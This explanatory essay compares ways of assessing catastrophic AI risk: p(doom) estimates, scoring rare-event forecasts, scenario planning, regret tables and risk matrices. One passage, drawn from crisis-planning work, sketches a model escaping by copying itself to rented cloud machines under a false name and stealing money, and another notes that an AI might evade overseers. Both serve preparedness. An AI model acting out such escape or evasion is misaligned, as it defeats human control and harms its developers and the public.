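Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster G gives the same forecasts as F, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor find that F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

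Their answer depends on an assumption, stated in passing, that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". F may by chance get many toss-ups while G gets many near-certainties, and this affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. With the logarithmic score, F's average lead is roughly 0.01², or 0.0001, per question, while the variance of each forecaster's scores is about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed then grows roughly as 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million. With the Brier score, the lead is roughly 0.01³, and the number needed grows as 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion.

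Forecasting contests usually put the same questions to everyone, which greatly reduces the number of questions needed to tell F and G apart. The following calculation is not in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. When the true probability is 1% or more, F and G give identical forecasts and get identical scores, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the one question in 100 with a true probability below 1% can separate them.

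Take such a question, with true probability p, under the logarithmic rule. If the event doesn't happen, F beats G by ln(1 − p) − ln(0.99), which is close to 0.01 − p. If it does happen, F loses to G by ln(0.01/p). F's expected lead is therefore about

0.01 − p − p ln(0.01/p).

Averaged over all values of p between 0 and 1%, this comes to 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 0.05. After n such questions F's total lead averages 0.0025n, with a standard deviation of 0.05√n. If the total follows a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average is 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

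0.0025n = 1.645 × 0.05√n, so √n = 32.9 and n ≈ 1,080.

Since questions below 1% make up one in 100, the full set is about 108,000 questions. For the Brier score, the average lead is 0.000033 and the standard deviation is 0.00058, which gives about 810 questions below 1% and 81,000 in all.

| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, below 1% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 108,000 | 1,080 |
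| Brier | 1 trillion | 81,000 | 810 |

The bell-curve approximation is slightly too favorable here, because only about five of the 1,080 rare events would happen. With a more exact calculation, both totals fall between 100,000 and 150,000. But an evaluator could skip nearly all of those questions by asking only about events that G rates at 1%.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should expect about three of them to happen. If the true chances are closer to one in a million, almost certainly none will, a result that would occur only about 5% of the time if the 1% estimates were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So researchers can check whether someone exaggerates rare risks in general if they can find several hundred suitable questions.

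This method still can't test forecasts of extinction by AI. Extinction is a single event, and evaluators can score forecasts of it only if it doesn't happen, in which case the lowest forecast scores best. Questions about lesser AI disasters would help less than their number suggests, because many of them depend on the same unknowns, such as whether alignment works. Several hundred forecasts that all depend on one fact are closer to a single test. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasting skill may not carry over from one subject to another. For example, few people would believe a brilliant election forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year.

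Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept those results but doubt that they extend to forecasts of extinction. When there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's forecasts is to start from the last published median, so the estimates would converge without becoming more accurate.

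Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on the economy, because enough of those forecasts can be checked to show who forecasts well. But they warn that the definitions in the questions matter. Over 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would prefer forecasts of changes in the labor market or of military spending on AI. They wrote that estimates of extinction risk could in theory become reliable one day, "though we aren't holding our breath". Shendruk was still citing their argument in September 2026.

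### Why the estimates spread so widely

Harford also raised the scoring problem in 2026. Tetlock made pundits accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. He is more hopeful about a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill 10% of the world's population. People will be able to observe the smaller disasters, and Harford thinks these might reveal something about the larger ones.

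titotal gives an example of how little they might reveal. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks that deadly. titotal extended the line to the whole human race and got a three in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years, then advised readers not to take the number very seriously. The data cover attacks that differ in size by a factor of about 1,000, and the line has to run on for another factor of 10 million. If it bends down only slightly along the way, the answer falls a thousandfold or more. The slope also changed considerably over the 50 years. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so a similar line for AI would have less behind it, and it would describe existing systems rather than the future ones people fear.

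According to titotal, the trouble with the probability of extinction is that it has no obvious lower bound. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population can still tell that it isn't 20 billion and, since most people have heard of the country, that it is probably more than 10,000. But AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction within the next five years anywhere from one in 10 to one in 100 billion. The missing lower bound matters less for decisions than for agreement, because a government that would act only above 0.2% doesn't need to know whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. However, the experts also disagree about whether the chance is closer to 0.01% or 10%, which would change the government's decision.

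The wording of the question can change the answer by almost as much. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. The institute later reminded participants of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the odds in the form "1 in X". The median was then one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. At least one of these answers must be far off. Asking for a percentage may lead people to give numbers above 1%, and the lightning example may have led them to give lower ones. However, the participants were members of the public, and wording may have less effect on people who have thought about the question for years.

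titotal also describes a mistake that passes for modesty. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance that Yellowstone erupts catastrophically within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer 700 times too high. Ignorance about an event is no reason to consider it fairly likely, since most of the things that one could imagine happening never do. But Ed's error is visible only because geologists have a better number. In the case of AI nobody does, so the story warns against arriving at 5% by Ed's reasoning without showing that 5% is too high.

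Forecasters also influence one another. If a prominent thinker puts the risk from some new danger at 5%, others start from that figure, and it soon becomes the moderate position. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the resulting consensus on AI is biased upward. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Other pressures push estimates down. titotal mentions the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present, and the wish to avoid distressing information. Coxon, in the resignation post that Axios reproduced, accused executives and senior researchers of sounding calmer in the press than they do in private. Nobody has measured these effects, so they widen the range of believable estimates without showing whether to correct them up or down.

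### Borrowed authority

Most of the public never see these arguments. Gold objects that people hear a number from someone whose job title includes "alignment science" and take it for an expert's finding. Epidemiologists forecasting Covid-19 had earlier outbreaks to compare, populations to study and well-tested biology. Gold points out that Hubinger, who graduated from college in 2019, has none of these advantages. Shendruk similarly writes that a p(doom) is backed by the speaker's reputation instead of data. In her view, combining many such estimates doesn't help because it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number".

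Youth does not explain the estimates, however. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He also shares the critics' low opinion of such figures, telling CNN that anyone who gives one is "just making a wild guess", according to Scribner. Hinton evidently sees no conflict between giving a number and calling it a guess. Critics would reply that headlines are more likely to include the number than the disclaimer.

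Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be around to count it. The record would look the same whether such predictions were hopeless or just premature. The failed prophecies do show that people tend to believe the end is near on poor evidence. That is a good reason to ask what evidence supports a new prediction, which is all that Gold, and Narayanan and Kapoor, require.

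### Figures that lose their conditions

A probability means little without its event and its deadline, and people tend to leave out both when they repeat it. Shendruk quoted Hubinger as saying "within the next decade" and a few lines later moved his deadline to 2030. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and credits both to Coxon.

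If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over the decade from September 2026 would amount to about 4% by the end of 2030. Keeping the 10% but moving the deadline to the end of 2030 therefore more than doubles the estimated risk for those years, and a reader who saw only the later version could not tell that the estimate had changed.

The meaning of Dario Amodei's 25% has shifted further as others have reported it. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so he was probably not offering a careful forecast. He did not mention extinction. But the Axios article explained p(doom)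 as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* turned his answer into a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* stayed closer to his words, and took them to cover threats to social systems and serious misuse of AI as well as existential risks.

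In June 2026 the interviewer Emily Chang described the figure to Amodei as a 10% to 25% chance of civilizational collapse. He did not correct her and went on to explain where he thought the danger came from. The summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), credits him with the estimate, although Chang had supplied both the number and the event. Collapse is probably the closest description of what he means. A civilization can collapse and leave many survivors, so his estimate of the chance of human extinction must be lower than 25% and could be far lower.

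Some retellings add a condition instead of removing one. Maxwell added "without proper safeguards", and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026) describes Amodei's estimate as the chance of catastrophic harm "if not properly regulated". These additions change the meaning a great deal, because the risk without safeguards should be higher than the overall risk.

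They also expose a gap in the original estimates, which don't make clear what efforts to prevent catastrophe they assume. Another reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and climate scientists can describe a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. Hubinger doesn't specify in his post whether his 10% allows for the treaties, bans and better safeguards that warnings like his might bring about. An official deciding whether to adopt one of these measures needs to know the risk both with and without it.

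## The case for scenarios in place of probabilities

An accurate forecast can still leave a planner unprepared. In a 1996 book on scenarios, the strategy writer Kees van der Heijden describes meeting planners from a large maker of mainframes, the big central computers used by companies and governments. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Harford, who retells the story, notes that the forecast might have been perfectly accurate. The company still needed to know whether customers would want mainframes or laptops and game consoles.

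More work on the demand figures would not have suggested that mainframes' share of computing might fall. A defender of forecasting could answer that the planners picked the wrong quantity and should have estimated that share, but somebody first had to imagine that it might fall.

Some analysts think AI risk assessment suffers from the same failure of imagination. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. With advanced AI, many possible harms have never happened, and nobody has thought of them, so analysts cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

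This argument still allows probabilities for events defined only by their outcome, as Hubinger defined the death of all humans. Such a definition also covers disasters nobody has imagined. But the assessor then has no causes to study when estimating the probability, and an official who receives the figure learns nothing about what to prevent.

### From a source of danger to a tested plan

A scenario writer begins with a source of danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself from its developer's computers to rented cloud computers. The writer then traces the causal chain. The model might obtain login details, rent the machines under a false name and steal money to keep paying for them.

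Next the writer names the barriers that could stop the chain of events, such as the developer's security monitoring, the cloud company's checks on its customers and a government order to switch the machines off. The writer must also define the harm, perhaps as thefts of more than $1 billion, so that readers can tell whether the scenario ends in disaster.

Officials can then test their plans against the scenario. Mengesha and colleagues suggest they ask who would detect the escape, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. Without estimating the chance of an escape, a government could discover that no agency has the power to shut down the machines.

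Planners need several scenarios, because a plan made for one may not work for any other. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. The register was right to put a pandemic at the top, and the planners' mistake was to prepare for only one kind. Mengesha and colleagues use the case as evidence against planning by likelihood, but it is a better argument for writing several scenarios than for dropping the ranking.

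Officials can generate a varied set of scenarios systematically. The work behind the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) began in 2023 with five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, including how capable AI would become and who would have access to it. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The office discarded those it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors and five updated scenarios. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks.

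The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is, because it holds that more data and calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. But its staff had already made rough judgments of likelihood when they ruled out implausible combinations. The scenarios also assume that the British government takes no action, which gives departments a baseline that most estimates of extinction risk lack.

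### Choosing a plan without weighting the futures

In April 1982 a British fleet set out to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. At the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, skeptics challenged colleagues who championed computer simulations of combat to predict how the war would go. Their colleagues declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight. The skeptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions. RAND researchers later answered that analysts could run an imperfect model many times under different assumptions to see which choice of forces would cope with the widest range of wars.

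Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied this thinking to long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They wanted planners to ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests across a vast range of futures, instead of asking what the future will bring. In this method, called robust decision making, analysts simulate a plan in many futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, revise it and test it again. A robust plan does tolerably well compared with the alternatives in most of those futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the goal as improving decisions rather than predictions.

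The method can involve a lot of calculation. An early study compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The researchers generated 1,611 futures that were all consistent with the previous 50 years of economic history but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of the 21st century. Subsidies alone and doing nothing consistently did worse than the other options. Taxes alone did best if climate damage was low and new technology spread easily. Otherwise, taxes combined with subsidies did best. Planners for advanced AI have no comparable record to check a model against, so they must rely more on written stories and judgment.

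Analysts often compare plans by their regret, meaning how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for the future that arrives:

regret = cost of the chosen policy − cost of the cheapest policy in that future.

Suppose a government can wait, prepare by hiring inspectors and passing emergency powers, or halt the development of more capable AI. The table gives invented costs in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

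| Policy | AI progress stalls | Criminals misuse AI | Developers lose control of AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 300 (180) | 900 (550) | 550 |
| Prepare | 50 (50) | 120 (0) | 400 (50) | 50 |
| Halt | 350 (350) | 350 (230) | 350 (0) | 350 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will prepare, and it can decide this without estimating how likely each future is. A more cautious government might compare only the highest cost each policy could lead to. Those costs are 900, 400 and 350, so it would halt, the policy with the 350 maximum. Someone still has to choose which rule to use, so leaving out the probabilities does not make the decision neutral.

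### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want different people to supply the scenarios and the probabilities. They draw on the example of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which sends insurers descriptions of hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb scatters radioactive material over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description gives the street corner and the wind direction, and insurers estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

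For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story and send it to underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. They would estimate how likely the disaster is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their answers with estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already occurred, publish the story and the result, and then write another story. Each round would add a previously unimagined disaster to the assessment. A good story also includes a point where someone could have prevented the loss, so officials can see where to intervene.

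The terrorism program is a precedent for only half of this, because it asks insurers how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Likelihood is harder to use because the chance of a bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so a useful probability has to cover a class of similar attacks. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of a scenario's detail underwriters need.

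Their formal model shows what an analyst misses by not speculating. Suppose imagined disasters of type 1 strike λ₁ times a year on average and cost ξ₁ each time. The expected loss from them is then λ₁ξ₁ a year. An analyst who never speculates systematically will still notice some of this danger, a fraction π₁. Across all types of disaster, the analyst's estimate falls short by

(1 − π₁)λ₁ξ₁ + (1 − π₂)λ₂ξ₂ + …

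If three types of disaster each strike once in 50 years and cost $10 billion each time (the figures are invented), the expected loss is $600 million a year. An analyst who notices a quarter of the danger puts it at $150 million. This analyst underestimates how often disasters happen and how much losses vary, but not necessarily how bad each disaster is. Carpenter and colleagues find that speculation helps most in the early rounds and when other analysts are slow to notice new dangers on their own.

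These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. A total that leaves out real dangers will be too low. Including speculative dangers improves the estimate only if underwriters price them reasonably well, and Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. Suppose the underwriters instead put every loss at twice its true size. The full estimate becomes $1.2 billion, which is $600 million too high. The analyst who notices only a quarter of the danger estimates $300 million, which is $300 million too low and so only half as far off. Doubling is a small error in this field, where rewording a question about extinction changed the public's median answer 600,000-fold.

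The model also assumes that disasters are independent of one another, that rounds of speculation are too, and that nobody forgets a story. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new technique. They add that an AI system working against its overseers might deliberately do something that no published story covers, so some stories should stay private.

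The agency writes the scenarios and separate underwriters estimate their probabilities, partly to prevent panic. Underwriters who did not write a terrifying story can still decide that its chance is close to zero. This depends on the underwriters staying calm, which is an unexplained assumption of the model. If they share the writers' fear, a single exaggerated estimate can push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban the technology. Such false alarms are more likely in the early rounds, when speculation is also supposed to help most.

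### Planning for an AI crisis

Mengesha and colleagues leave out likelihoods and ask what a government must be able to do in a crisis. They object that Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. They think these rules exclude the kind of novel, highly uncertain risks that advanced AI poses.

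Their 28 scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and biological attacks and cyberattacks that use AI. For each danger they chose three yes-or-no questions in advance, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. When several fitted, they took the more severe. For each scenario, raters judge whether a given government power would help, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also judge how effective the power would be and what harm it might do to others.

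In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of the 65 powers on their list, each at most twice. International joint action and mobilizing government institutions ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. If a full study found the same, governments could begin with these two powers before agreeing on how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept. The exception among the rules was one that counted only powers able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing the deployment of an AI system in 32%. Mengesha and colleagues put little weight on the ranking. The ratings were few and all came from people who had worked on the project, so the pilot mainly shows that the method can produce a ranking.

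### Why detailed stories seem likely

Scenario writers add detail to make a story useful, but the detail can also make it more convincing than it should be. Two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students made a similar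 mistake about a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. On average, they put the chance of such a flood at 2.2%, but the chance of an earthquake in California causing one at 3.1%.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this result to futurists and asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to each prediction. Each added detail can make a prediction sound more plausible while making it less probable.

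Advocates of scenarios can interpret the Istanbul result in their favor. The first group's answer may have been too low because they had not thought of an invasion of Poland, which the story mentioned to the second group. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment cannot show which was closer to the truth.

The error is harder to explain as an oversight when the same person answers both questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave the second group the higher percentage. When other students were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% when students also had to say how many of the men were over 55. Students were therefore less easily misled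 when they used whole numbers and spelled out more of the estimate.

This is a problem for Carpenter and colleagues, who want stories rich in causal detail. Keeping writers and underwriters apart does not solve it, because the forecasters in Istanbul showed the effect with a story about Poland that they had not written. An agency could reduce the effect by asking underwriters to estimate the probability of the general outcome before showing them the story.

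Tversky and Kahneman also warned of the opposite error. When two outcomes are equally probable, people who judge by scenarios tend to think the one that follows from a single chain of likely steps is more likely than the one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Someone who reads one vivid story about AI could therefore overestimate how likely that story is and still underestimate the overall danger.

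### Setting priorities without likelihoods

Touzet and colleagues want scenarios to come with estimates because a government cannot prepare for everything. They also hold that estimates without scenarios cannot give a comprehensive picture of the risk.

A planner who assigns no probabilities to the scenarios still weights them by choosing which ones to include. The table above could include a fourth future, in which AI causes losses of $9 trillion unless the government has halted its development. Waiting and preparing would each cost 9,000 in that future and halting would still cost 350, so the largest regret from preparing would rise from 50 to 8,650. The rule would then favor halting, even if everyone agreed that the fourth future had a one-in-a-billion chance.

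Users of robust decision making more often look for the policy that does acceptably well in the most futures, which makes one extreme case less decisive. If a regret of 100 or less is acceptable, preparing passes in three of the four futures and halting passes in two. But if someone adds two more versions of the same catastrophe, halting passes in four of the six futures, while preparing still passes in three.

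The US government used 15 national planning scenarios to work out what its emergency services needed, and 12 of them concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this kind of bias toward one threat by fixing the distinctions between scenarios in advance. They concede that the mix of scenarios in their library still implicitly weights some threats more than others, and that explicit weights would reintroduce the predictions they wanted to avoid.

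Planners can also bring in probabilities at the end, by working out the break-even points between the policies, as with the $1 billion safeguard. Suppose that only the first and third futures in the original table are possible, and that loss of control has probability q. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are

wait: 900q; prepare: 50 + 350q; halt: 350.

Preparing has the lowest expected loss if the chance q is between about 9% and 86%. Waiting is best below that range, and halting is best above it. Two officials who put q at 15% and 60% could therefore agree to prepare without settling their disagreement.

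## The case for risk matrices, bands and order-of-magnitude estimates

People who favor risk bands point out that officials can often decide without an exact figure. An assessor who could not defend an estimate of 3% may still be able to defend a range of 1% to 5%, which may be enough to rank the risk against others and choose a response. Governments have used bands this way for years, mostly in risk matrices.

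### Britain's grid of national risks

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on July 14, 2026. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

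Assessors first describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, which is the worst version that is still plausible once they exclude highly unlikely extremes. Otherwise, they might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In the reasonable worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill.

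The assessors then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two for malicious threats such as terrorism, which can change faster. They convert this chance to a score from 1 to 5, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The impact score also runs from 1 to 5 and reflects the most severe consequences across seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and the environment.

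| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The national assessment scores a pandemic 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and a terrorist attack in a public place 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact. Government departments and local emergency planners use the assessment to write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. Local planners also score the risks for their own area. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which uses the same likelihood bands, gives an international terrorist attack the highest likelihood score and the lowest impact score.

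The scores can mislead anyone who treats them as ordinary numbers. The top of each middle band is five times its bottom, so a risk that moves from 2 to 4 has become roughly 25 times as likely, not twice. The different time periods also make scores harder to compare. A terrorist threat with a 15% chance over two years scores 4. If the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be 33%, and a flood with that chance would score 5.

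The government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden event, and assesses it by a separate method instead of giving it its own cell on the grid. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide published in July keeps that classification and includes AI in the grid only as a factor that worsens other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

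### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a two-by-two matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and split each scale at 0.5. A risk above 0.5 on both scales rates high, a risk above 0.5 on only one rates medium, and the rest rate low.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Rating |
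|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| B | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Medium |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

Risk B has nearly twice the expected harm of A, but A gets the higher rating. Cox also found that the ratings can be worse than random when common hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do for C and D. Their product is then below 0.125 for every medium risk and at least 0.125 for every low risk, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would start with the smaller ones.

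A single cell can also contain very different risks. Suppose a cell covers likelihoods from 0.1% to 1% and harms from 10,000 to 1,000,000 deaths. Expected harm then ranges from 10 deaths (0.001 × 10,000) in one corner to 10,000 deaths (0.01 × 1,000,000) in the opposite corner. Two risks in this cell look identical even if one is a thousand times worse. Ziosi and colleagues, who cite Cox, warn that scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, particularly when officials use them to allocate money or to compare risks from different fields.

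Careful design can limit how often a risk matrix puts risks in the wrong order. Suppose every band on both axes is tenfold, and a cell's rating is the sum of its two scores. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range of expected harm, and two risks can be in the wrong order only when their ratings differ by one. Someone who treats neighboring ratings as a tie can therefore trust the rest of the ranking, provided the assessors chose the right cells. This modest guarantee may be all a planner needs when comparing dozens of unrelated dangers.

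A grid can't correct for a scenario that nobody plotted. The British register represents each risk, or each variant of a risk, by one reasonable worst case. In the hospital extortion example, an assessor who chose the $200 million year as the reasonable worst case would omit the $2 billion year, which accounts for most of the expected loss.

### How an assessor bands an AI risk

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply bands to AI systems, starting from the kind of analysis that nuclear engineers developed with fault trees. They argue that assessors of unprecedented events should look for the right order of magnitude instead of an exact probability, and they built a spreadsheet workbook for this. They also cover many dangers roughly rather than a few in depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be worth more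 than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

An assessor works through a list of the system's abilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could damage. For each item, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that item alone were at its highest plausible level. This includes harm from the system's skill at dangerous tasks and from its mistakes on useful ones. The assessor then turns the most serious answers into scenarios, each with a chain of causes that ends in a defined harm.

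To find the likelihood band, the assessor splits the scenario into steps. For deliberate misuse, a simple version is

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose an assessor estimates a 50% chance that a model can find serious flaws in the software of a power grid. If it can, there is a 10% chance that someone uses it for an attack, and an attack has a 4% chance of causing a long blackout. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.2%, which falls in the band from 0.1% to 1%. Test results can inform individual steps. If testers bypassed a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, the assessor would check how closely the test resembled the scenario, then treat the result as partial evidence about the chance of misuse.

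The assessor also picks one of six severity levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. One scenario can have several pairs, so the assessor can record both a likely small harm and an unlikely large one.

Much of the value of bands comes from the log kept with them. For each scenario, assessors record their assumptions and reasons, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the estimate would change if a key assumption were wrong. They also record which version of the system they examined, how much access they had and what period the estimate covers. A critic who rejects one assumption can then revise the band without starting again. When a team does the assessment, members first make separate estimates, then compare their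 reasoning where the estimates differ widely. They do not have to agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

The resulting report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of features and overall. It also has a chart of six kinds of damage to society, such as failing infrastructure and the breakdown of government. A separate grid shows the number of scenarios in each cell.

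Keeping the highest estimate guards against complacency about any one scenario, but the headline level can still understate the total risk. Suppose assessors find 20 independent scenarios, each with a 0.9% chance of killing at least 500 million people. Each scenario is level 8, so the card shows 8, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 17%, which would be level 9. To see this, a reader would have to notice the 20 entries in the other grid and combine their probabilities.

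The conversion table also has Cox's problem, partly because its severity bands widen from a factor of 20 at the bottom to a factor of more than 140 near the top. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths) gets level 7, while a 0.09% chance of 400 million deaths (360,000 expected deaths) gets level 6. For extinction, the table puts both Hubinger's "more than 10%" and a forecaster's 2% at level 9, and everything from 0.01% to 1% at level 8. This is convenient for a regulator who would act at level 8, but it hides much of the disagreement, which matters to anyone deciding how much to give up for safety.

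To give assessors a feel for small probabilities, Wisakanto and colleagues also list familiar events for each band, but some are in the wrong band. Rolling a double six three times in a row, a 1 in 46,656 chance, is listed in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200 in a five-card deal) is in a rarer band than a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000), when it should be the other way round. The workbook is an early test version and these errors are easy to fix, but assessors of AI risk have nothing as reliable as the calculated odds for dice and cards to check their bands against.

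### Tiers and limits

Putting a risk in a band does not settle how to respond to it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes categories of expected harm with responses decided in advance. A system might be rated "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" or "unacceptable", and a company could not release one that remained "unacceptable" after every available safeguard had been applied.

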